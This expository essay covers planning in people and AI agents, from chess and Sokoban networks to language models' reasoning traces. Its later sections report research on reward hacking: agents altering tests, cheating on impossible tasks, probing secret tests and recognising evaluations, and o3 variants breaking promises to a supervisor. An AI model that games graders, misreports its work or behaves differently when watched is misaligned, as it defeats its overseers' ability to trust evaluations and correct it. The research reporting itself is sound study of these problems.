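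Turner agrees that it matters where plans come from, and thinks people's plans mostly come from sound sources. Someone who cares about animals and someone who cares about profit think of different plans because different things have worked for them before. He argues that someone whose habits of thought grew out of getting diamonds will think of plans for getting diamonds, and rarely of plans for fooling themselves about diamonds. This fits the evidence that good options come to mind because they turned out well, although that evidence is about dinners and months of the year. The argument is less reassuring for someone whose past successes came from impressing people.

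Shah's other objection concerns values that are slightly wrong. A boy might value challenges that require hard work, instead of hard work itself, and so enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. He exploits no evaluation and sincerely pursues what he values, but his mother is no better off. Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, as the two good pupils show. Shah thinks this depends on how the values differ from the intended ones. In his view, a missing tendency here or there may be harmless, but someone skilled at pursuing the wrong thing will get a lot of it.

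Shah also doubted that a sincere planner escapes the pressure on her own judgement. Suppose a manufacturer truly values diamonds and finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. She has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, and each further saving gives her a reason to loosen the standard. Turner replied that this manufacturer may stumble on an error and would want to avoid it, whereas an exploiter wants to find one. Shah was not convinced that the contrast holds. In his view, a planner who never questions her own evaluation has nothing to call an error, and one who does question it will want to avoid what she herself considers errors. That includes the Bill who longs to believe in his diamonds. Before he put electrodes in his brain, he might well do some research to make sure that the person enjoying the belief would still be him.

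This disagreement is about whose standard counts. Bill makes no mistake by his own standard, and only someone who thinks he ought to want diamonds will say that he does. The problem is milder for ordinary people because they usually have a second standard, drawn from the choices they regret and the mistakes they see others make.

Wei Dai, another commenter, thought people are still less safe than Turner suggests. They join cults and adopt destructive ideologies, even though they consider few plans and don't want to be fooled. If such ideas are common enough, even a little searching will find one. Turner replied that most of these cases involve other people shaping ideas to win believers. Dai answered that many strange religions and philosophies began with someone honestly trying to settle a hard question. Turner partly conceded the point about how common dangerous ideas are, but said this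 didn't affect his main claim, which was only that people don't go looking for ideas that fool them.

People also cannot avoid the risk by giving up the search for good plans. One commenter objected that planning is useful, so the task is to keep its benefits while limiting its dangers. Turner agreed that nobody can or needs to stop planning. He advised against searching everywhere and suggested letting one's values guide which kinds of plans to explore. Dai pointed out that charity funders receive a stream of proposals, some written to exploit their weaknesses, and respond by making their checks harder to fool. Turner accepted that this is sensible when such applicants already exist, but he thought nobody designing a team from scratch would include members whose aim was to impress the funder.

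A last critic, commenting on Turner's follow-up essay, argued that people do sometimes turn a value into something they maximise. Suppose the hard-working boy has to study alone on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never scolds him. Few of his old habits help, because they were suited to classrooms. But he can notice that he values hard work, adopt it as an explicit goal, and check each new distraction against it. This makes him far more adaptable, though an explicit goal can leave things out. The critic imagined a kind person who reduces "don't kill", "cheer people up" and "be a good friend" to one principle and follows it to an extreme that violates the original values.

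Another reader replied that the boy's existing motives must have led him to adopt the goal, and would go on influencing how he pursued it. Children who want to be good friends seldom stop wanting that when they take up a moral philosophy. This seems right about most people. They have many motives besides their explicit goals, and a plan that scores well on the goal but conflicts with the other motives feels wrong to them. The teacher's scoring sheet is an explicit goal of this kind. Following it alone could have led her to an enormous cellar, but she also wanted somewhere pleasant to live.

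## How trained AI agents search before they act

The teacher's other motives acted as a check on her scoring sheet. Whether a trained AI agent has a similar check depends partly on whether it evaluates and compares many plans before it acts. An agent can look ahead because programmers wrote a search into it, because its neural network learned to look ahead during training, or because it writes out its reasoning before it chooses. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a chess position into an output such as a move. A programmed search can be read in the program's code. Learned lookahead is hidden in the weights, and written reasoning is easy to read but may have little to do with the choice that follows it.

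### Search that programmers write

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, combines a network with a search. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program built on a neural network, follows the same method, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The network has two outputs. Its *policy* gives each legal move a probability, and its *value* estimates how the game will end. The search grows a decision tree one position at a time, and in each position it follows the move with the highest priority:

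priority = average value found so far + c × policy probability × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

Here c is a constant that sets how much the policy counts. Suppose c is 1, values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and the search has passed through a position 100 times. Move A has a policy probability of 80%, 90 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its priority is 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19. Move B has a probability of 20%, 10 visits and an average value of 0.05, so its priority is 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23. The search visits B next, although A has the higher average value so far. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

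The search visits a move only a few times if its policy probability is tiny. People seem to choose a dinner in a similar way, since unlikely options such as sardines on toast seldom come to mind. The search also gives some protection when the value output overrates a position, because it returns to that position more often and reaches later positions where the mistake may show up.

AlphaZero searches using the rules of the game, while its successor MuZero does the same kind of search using a learned model of its environment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses MuZero as its standard example of a planning agent.

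Leela's developers train it on games against itself, partly by adjusting its policy to match the share of visits that the search gave each move. The network then immediately suggests much of what the search took many steps to find. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) uses the term *internalization* for a system's shift from carrying out a procedure in many steps to carrying it out in far fewer after its weights change. People may do something similar when a habit stores the result of earlier planning. A network that has absorbed a search might still run a version of it in its layers, or it might have learned shortcuts that reach the same answers.

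### Lookahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela's policy network looks ahead when the search is switched off. Without search, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It passes a position through 15 layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not, since these were the most likely to need lookahead.

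"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used *activation patching* to measure how much the network's choice of move depends on its activations for each square. It altered each board slightly so that the best move changed, ran the network on both boards, and copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered board into the run on the original. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect. Patching it in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Excluding squares where an effect was expected, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

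Networks of this type use components called *attention heads* to pass information between squares. One head often passed information from the landing square of the later move to that of the immediate one. When Jenner and colleagues cut this link, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's 4,095 other links together had a much smaller effect.

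They also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from the activations. It predicted the player's next move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so most of the information came from what the network had learned.

These tests covered only difficult positions with one best line of play, and did not show whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves, although a probe could read it only poorly. How far ahead the network looked varied greatly with the type of position.

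### When a learned preference overrides lookahead

A chess network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues converted Leela's activations after each layer into a choice of move, to see what it would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles of this kind, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found lookahead there too, with somewhat smaller effects.

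Of the winning moves that the network dropped, 87.3% were in lines with a piece sacrifice, and 68.3% of the time it played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, was overriding the network's lookahead. To test this, they adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 that it had failed before, but it also failed 129 that it had solved, so the preference for safety sometimes helps.

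In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network played. A program that simply chose the move with the highest evaluation would therefore not have played the quiet move in those puzzles. Volunteers who avoided large losses in the experiment by Huys and colleagues made similar mistakes, but the explanation there was that they stopped looking ahead when they reached a loss. Leela's network avoided the sacrifice even though it represented what came afterward.

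With search switched on, the full program solves these puzzles if it has enough time. But the search takes longer than it would using the second-to-last layer's suggestions, because the final layer lowers the probability of the right move.

### Plans inside a box-pushing program

The clearest evidence of plans in a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a program that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves. It had no search and no explicit model of the game, so it was model-free in the sense of the two-step task. Yet programs of this type have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, and they do better with extra time before the first move.

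As the two-step task showed, a sophisticated habit can look like planning from the outside. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for signs that it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

Researchers studied a network that plays a box-pushing game on an 8 × 8 board. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board alone. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers kept the player still for five steps, which suggests that the network was using the time to improve its plan.

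The network seemed to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. The evidence that it evaluated plans is weaker, because it consists of examples. In one, the network traced a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They then changed the network's activations to mark the short route as one it would never use and the start of the long route as one it would take. If the network acted on its plan, it should take the long route. The table shows how often it did after changes based on the trained probes and after random changes of similar size.

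| Change made to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, using probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network followed the altered plan much more often than chance would explain, although less reliably when the researchers redirected a box. The researchers made simple levels for this test, producing each set of 200 by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

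Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a similar Sokoban network plans. Certain groups of activations, which they call path channels, each represent movement in one direction. A high activation on a square means a box or the player will leave that square in that direction. The network's weights extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, a negative activation appears there and spreads back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can take over. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

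When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. For a random 37 of the path channels, the fall was 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

This is a kind of pruning, and it takes a route's feasibility into account. But routes compete piece by piece, so the network does not need to list complete plans and score each one. It can therefore plan many steps ahead without ranking whole options, as a teacher does when she ranks forty flats. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. Walking across an empty room takes several steps but few decisions, so this number is not comparable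 with a depth of five moves in a board game.

### Information that a language model holds but does not use

Language models generate text one short piece at a time, but they could also look ahead inside the network. Rhyme can test this, because a poet who knows how a line must end can prepare for it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models from three families the first line of a couplet and examined their activations at the line break, before the models wrote the second line. In the largest models of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme substantially better from activations at the line break than from those one word later.

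Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completed lines switched to the new rhyme. In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, almost none did. Those models still used the rhyming word in the first line and did not depend on the rhyme information at the line break, although it was present there. This does not show that they cannot plan, because the word in the first line is enough to find a rhyme.

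How far a network can look ahead in one pass also depends on its number of layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a k-layer network that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead along the links of a graph, so six layers reach 9 steps and ten layers reach 129. The result shows what networks can learn from suitable training examples, but it does not measure any existing language model. The limit does not apply to a model that writes out its reasoning, because it can use the text of one step as input to the next.

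### Deliberation that language models write out

Many recent language models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Some researchers argue that text produced piece by piece cannot support systematic search, while others point to these models' success in programming and mathematics. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning itself using four-in-a-row, which van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study people. The game is rarer online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves.

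The researchers entered 27 models in a tournament, counting a model twice if it played at two levels of reasoning effort. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. The developers of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete passages of reasoning, known as *traces*.

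Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 turn each trace into a decision tree showing every first move the model had considered, the replies it had imagined to each, and so on. They told GPT-5 to include only moves mentioned in the trace. If a model wrote that it could play in the centre, that the opponent would then block on the left, and that it could also play in a corner, the tree would have two first moves, one of them with a reply. To check the method, a person drew trees by hand for 140 traces. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the hand-drawn ones in 98.6% of cases and the same number of first moves in 87.9%. The trees matched exactly in 75.0% of cases, and the rest typically differed by a single move.

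Models that wrote larger trees won more often. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. The weights were the same, so the extra reasoning itself probably helped. But the trees were shallow, with a greatest depth that averaged 1.78 moves across the models (individual averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48), compared with the 4 to 6 inferred for people.

Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its share of wins (p = 0.0025), but depth did not once the researchers allowed for breadth (p = 0.82). This is weak evidence that depth is useless, because the comparison covers only 14 models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply. It is more useful alongside the next result, which uses thousands of individual moves.

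For each move, Chen and colleagues asked which way of using the tree best explained the model's choice. They scored positions by their unfinished lines and central pieces, then valued each first move with a formula:

value = (1 − γ) × score of the position + γ × value of the best continuation in the tree

At each later step, the side to move picks the continuation that is best for it. If γ is 1, only the ends of the branches count, as in a full search. If γ is 0, the chooser is *myopic* and ignores everything after the first move.

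Suppose move A leads to a position that scores 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to 1. Move B leads to a position that scores 3, which the best reply reduces to 2. A myopic player (γ = 0) takes A, and a player that searches fully (γ = 1) takes B. The preference switches from A to B when γ passes two-thirds.

The researchers could fit these rules to only 13 of the 14 models because the other produced too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted the choices of all 13 better than the full search did. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the model's move, the myopic rule was correct 1,236 times and the full search 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule did.

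A poor scoring formula could make deep search look useless, so Chen and colleagues tried a more general one that did not assume which patterns matter. The myopic rule still fitted all 13 models better than the full search. The best γ was zero for ten models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three, where deep branches may have had some influence. In simulations with known rules, the fitting method identified the right rule for 12 of the 13.

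### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A good fit shows that the tree and the choice are correlated, but the model might have made the same choice whatever it wrote. To test this, Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to label each paragraph by its role and the moves it simulated. They then deleted some of the paragraphs, gave the model the shortened trace as if it were its own, and made it answer immediately. The table shows how often the model's move changed.

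| What the researchers removed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The final decision and everything about the most discussed other move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| As in the first row, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the model's first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| As in the row above, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

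Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves, so the models were not just copying it. The discussion of the chosen move clearly mattered, but restoring the paragraphs that named only first moves recovered almost all of its effect, and restoring the opponent's replies added little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead without acting on it.

The test does not rule out deep lookahead, though. A paragraph such as "the centre square looks strongest" names only a first move, but the model may have reached that judgement by thinking through several replies. If so, the researchers deleted the steps of the lookahead but restored its result. The network may also look ahead internally when it reads the board, as Leela's does, without writing anything down. The first objection does not apply in the same way to the fitted rules, because they start from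 the whole tree and its deeper parts turn out to predict little. Together, the two results make a good case that these models depended mostly on a shallow comparison of first moves.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons. The models may be unable to carry a value back through a long text, or they may rely on rules of thumb about threats. They may also have learned to discount positions they imagine far ahead because they often get them wrong, which would be sensible. Each imagined step takes people effort, which discourages thinking that has no bearing on the choice. The models probably face less of this pressure.

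The comparison with people is imperfect. Chen and colleagues counted the moves that a language model wrote down, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues inferred depth from people's choices, using a computational model that may overestimate it. The people in that study had also practiced. Collins and colleagues found that a single step of lookahead best described people playing a new game, so the language models may resemble beginners.

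All the results come from one game, where the rules are short and every mistake is visible on the board. Developers have since replaced the models tested, and the researchers could not see the reasoning of some of them, including the strongest in the tournament. It is unclear whether newer systems use deep branches.

### Unfamiliar games and long tasks

Newer systems do far better on tasks that seem to need planning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI system scored less than 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*). In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

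OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) treats 62.7%, from the foundation's standard harness, as the figure to compare with other models. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. Neither score measures how far ahead the model looked, and since the model was the same, much of the difference probably comes from how well it kept track of what it had already found.

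The research organisation METR measures the *time horizon* of AI agents, which is the length of task an agent completes in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

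A long task does not necessarily require deep search. Suppose a 16-hour task consists of 96 steps of ten minutes each. If any failed step ruined the task, an agent would need a 99.3% success rate per step to finish half of such tasks. If it noticed and repaired nine failures in ten, a 93% success rate per step would be enough. It could reach either rate while planning only a step or two ahead, provided it knew which subgoal to aim at next.

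Agents have several substitutes for looking far ahead. Training may have stored the results of earlier searches in the weights. In a new game, an agent can try a move and see what happens, and in a programming task it can run the code. People do much the same when they cannot foresee how a project will end.

These substitutes fail when a mistake cannot be undone. In Sokoban, an agent that pushes a box into the wrong corner can learn from it only by starting again, and agents do better when they have extra time to plan before the first move. Some steps in long tasks also cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. To do well on these tasks, an agent must foresee the consequences of such steps or have learned to avoid them.

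Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the time horizons show that success requires deep search over evaluated plans. These results do not rule out that the best agents use it, because an agent that compares a thousand plans can get the same score as one that starts with a good first idea and corrects it along the way. Researchers could check by repeating the deletion test on current agents, in tasks with irreversible steps. They would need complete traces, but they had only summaries for the proprietary models in the four-in-a-row tournament.

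## What differs in AI agents: training against a grader, and cheap computation

The way people plan suggests an argument about AI agents, with three premises:

1. People solve new problems that take many steps.
2. They do so without aiming at high ratings from their own evaluations.
3. Whatever makes this possible in people is also present in trained AI agents.

If all three premises are true, trained agents should also be able to solve long, unfamiliar problems without aiming at their own evaluations. There is good evidence for the first premise in games and short tasks. The second is true of most people most of the time, although someone who leaves her bank statements unopened is an exception. Both are claims about people, so the conclusion about agents depends on the third.

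People seem to be protected partly because they think of options that worked before and compare only a few. They can also check a plan against their other motives and later experience. Some agents narrow their options in a similar way. Leela's policy keeps most legal moves out of its search, and the language models that played four-in-a-row mostly relied on a shallow comparison of first moves. But agents learn from a grader's scores, and they can generate and score new options very easily. Either difference could make the third premise false.

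### Learning from a grader's scores

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjustment depends on the score, not on how the agent earned it. An agent is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score without doing what the score's designers meant to measure.

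Suppose a grader runs tests on an agent's code and gives a point if they all pass, even if the agent altered the tests. On easy tasks, the agent writes correct code in 80% of its attempts and alters the tests in 5%, so about 6% of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats. On hard tasks, the agent writes correct code in only 1% of its attempts but still alters the tests in 5%, so 83% of the reinforced attempts are cheats.

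If the teacher overrates the tram, slow journeys lower its stored value, because she cares about the journey itself. But an agent that alters the tests gets full marks every time, so its experience never corrects it. Developers have to notice the cheating and repair the grader. People face graders too, and some pupils practise exam tricks, but pupils also learn a great deal from results that nobody marks.

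### How often agents cheat

Cheating is common when an agent has no honest way to succeed. Anthropic gave its models impossible coding problems and impossible tasks on a computer desktop, and counted how often they cheated. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates:

| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
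| Coding, no warning against cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with a warning | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, no warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, with a warning | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The warning reduced cheating in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the computer tasks after a warning, though that may be chance.

Cheating rates are lower on tasks that agents can usually complete honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That model and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints instead of meeting them, especially in harder versions. Unclear instructions also seem to increase cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that all three commercial coding agents it covers cheated, and did so far more on ambiguous problems, although only nine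 problems were ambiguous and 145 were clear.

Newer models differ even more. The security company Gray Swan tested leading models on 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and that Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself.

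A low rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model that recognises the test may behave better in it than elsewhere. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Nobody has shown that test recognition explains the 0.8%, but it makes the figure harder to interpret.

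The difficulty of a test's tasks also affects the apparent trend in cheating. Suppose an agent cheats on 30% of the problems it can't solve and never on the others. If it can't solve half of a set of problems, it cheats on 15% of the set. A better agent that can't solve 5% of the same set cheats on only 1.5%, though it is just as inclined to cheat when stuck. On a harder set where it can't solve half the problems, its rate is 15% again. In *EvilGenie*, cheating generally fell as models solved more of the problems, which is consistent with this explanation.

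*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) offers some support. It tested eight models on twenty coding tasks, with three runs of each, and models tried to cheat on all but two tasks. Those two were among the easiest, measured by how little the scores varied, and more models tended to try cheating on harder tasks. The study also concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. But it names only one recent Claude model, Claude Opus 4.8, and twenty tasks are too few to settle how that model behaves on much harder work.

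Cheating can also be hard to distinguish from poor work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 programming projects, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature, but not a second set that used the features together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but some did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap between the two scores was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as reward hacking, and it does show that a program can score well on the visible tests and still not work. But an agent that honestly built each feature and failed to check how they fitted together would produce the same gap.

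In a less ambiguous case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while being evaluated by METR, hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

### The grader's errors and the agent's own

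An agent that alters tests exploits an error in the grader, but it may correctly predict that doing so will earn full marks. Reward hacking alone is therefore not evidence that an agent exploits errors in its own judgement.

A commenter on Turner's essay suggested that an evaluation can have two parts, a prediction of what a plan will lead to and a score for that outcome. An agent that wants the outcome has a reason to correct a faulty prediction, but an agent that wants a high evaluation has no more reason to correct an error that favours its plan than the neighbour had to correct her scoring sheet.

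Reward hacking doesn't show that an agent is thinking about the grader. An agent might have learned a habit of marking difficult tests as "skip" without any idea that something is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues use the term *reward-seeking* for a model that pictures its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. For example, a reward-seeker with a good grader may behave impeccably.

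Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader to tell a reward-seeker from a model that wants to do what its developers intend. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had a coding task it could not complete without a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

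| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions favored the behavior they had learned the grader rewarded, the later one much more strongly. Most of the effect in the later version came from the copy that became honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The copy that learned the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents.

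Later versions might simply learn better from invented documents, so the researchers also tested neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader over users, leadership or an invented EU law grew during training, though the growth was uncertain in some tests. Their preferences among the other three authorities changed much less.

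The results show that reinforcement learning can make a model respond more to what it expects a grader to reward. They cover only versions of one model, o3, without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaved. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. This training seems to have made both models respond more to the grader's preferences, but by very different amounts. The cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, against 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

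*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment of this kind, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, took harmful and unauthorised actions in simulations, and wrote in its reasoning that it strongly wanted to satisfy the grader. But when there was no clear grader, or no misbehaviour that would earn a high score, it appeared to behave as its developers intended. The researchers also found no signs that it sought reward beyond the current task. METR likewise reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked.

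This evidence is about outside graders. An agent would go further if it adopted a grader's standard as its own and then favoured the errors in it. To test for this, researchers could give an agent a task that it believes nobody will score, such as planning a delivery route, and let it estimate journey times with a tool that ignores traffic. They could then tell it about the fault. If it corrected its estimates and changed its route, it would be acting like the teacher who corrects her scoring sheet. If it kept the faulty estimates because they made its route look better, or used them to find other overrated routes, that would be good evidence that it exploits its own evaluation.

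The difficult part is making sure the agent believes that nobody is scoring it. OpenAI reports that, by the end of o3's capabilities training, the model's reasoning about oversight was sometimes so elaborate that researchers couldn't tell whether it thought it was in a test. Højmark and colleagues show a model deciding to side with users because it expected graders to reward that, which someone who hadn't read its reasoning could mistake for loyalty.

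Researchers can also look inside the network. Højmark and colleagues describe two results from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, including some where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. If this representation also influenced which plans the model preferred on tasks without a grader, that would suggest it had become part of the model's own evaluation.

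### Choosing the best of many candidates

People stop comparing options partly because thinking takes effort. A language model can write hundreds of answers to the same question at once, and a program can score them all. In *best-of-N* selection, the program keeps the answer with the highest score:

chosen answer = the one of y₁, …, y_N with the highest r(x, y)

Here x is the question, y₁ to y_N are the answers, and r is the score from a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The method needs no further training of the language model. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger N can make it easier to find answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

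Gao and colleagues had described the resulting pattern by 2023. As N grows, quality rises, peaks and then falls, which researchers call *over-optimization*. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured it on three sets of reasoning problems, using a small language model from Meta's Llama family. Each problem has a correct answer, so they could check the reward model's choices against it. They also tested a remedy called *caution*, which lowers the score of unusual answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

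| Problems | Reward model, best result at any N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with caution, N = 512 | Caution alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the last set, choosing among 512 answers by score was only a tenth as accurate as choosing among a smaller number. Yu and colleagues explain that a reward model is fairly reliable on typical answers, but a large sample also contains strange ones, and some of those score highly for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as their formatting.

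The language model wrote each answer without seeing any scores, so the answers were not tailored to fool the grader. The selection step favored answers that the grader had scored too high. This is the optimizer's curse on a larger scale, with the largest errors among the highest-scoring answers.

Caution works by subtracting a penalty:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ × how unusual the answer is

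A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, and its prediction error measures how unusual an answer is. The cautious score is the reward model's score minus λ times this error. Suppose λ is 0.5, a plain answer scores 2.0 with an error of 0.4, and a strange answer scores 3.0 with an error of 3.0. Their cautious scores are 1.8 and 1.5, so the plain answer wins. Like the remedy for the optimizer's curse, this discounts an estimate more when it is less reliable.

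The most surprising result, in the last column, is that taking the most typical answer without using the reward model beat choosing by the reward model alone on all three sets, even at its best N. People do something similar when they start with options that are normal for them. But an agent that always took the most typical answer would miss the unusual solutions that make a wide search worthwhile. These results also come from one small language model and, mainly, one reward model.

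Selecting from many answers isn't always harmful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that best-of-N selection is optimal if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. It also shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be worse for training than a less accurate one, so a grader that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other.

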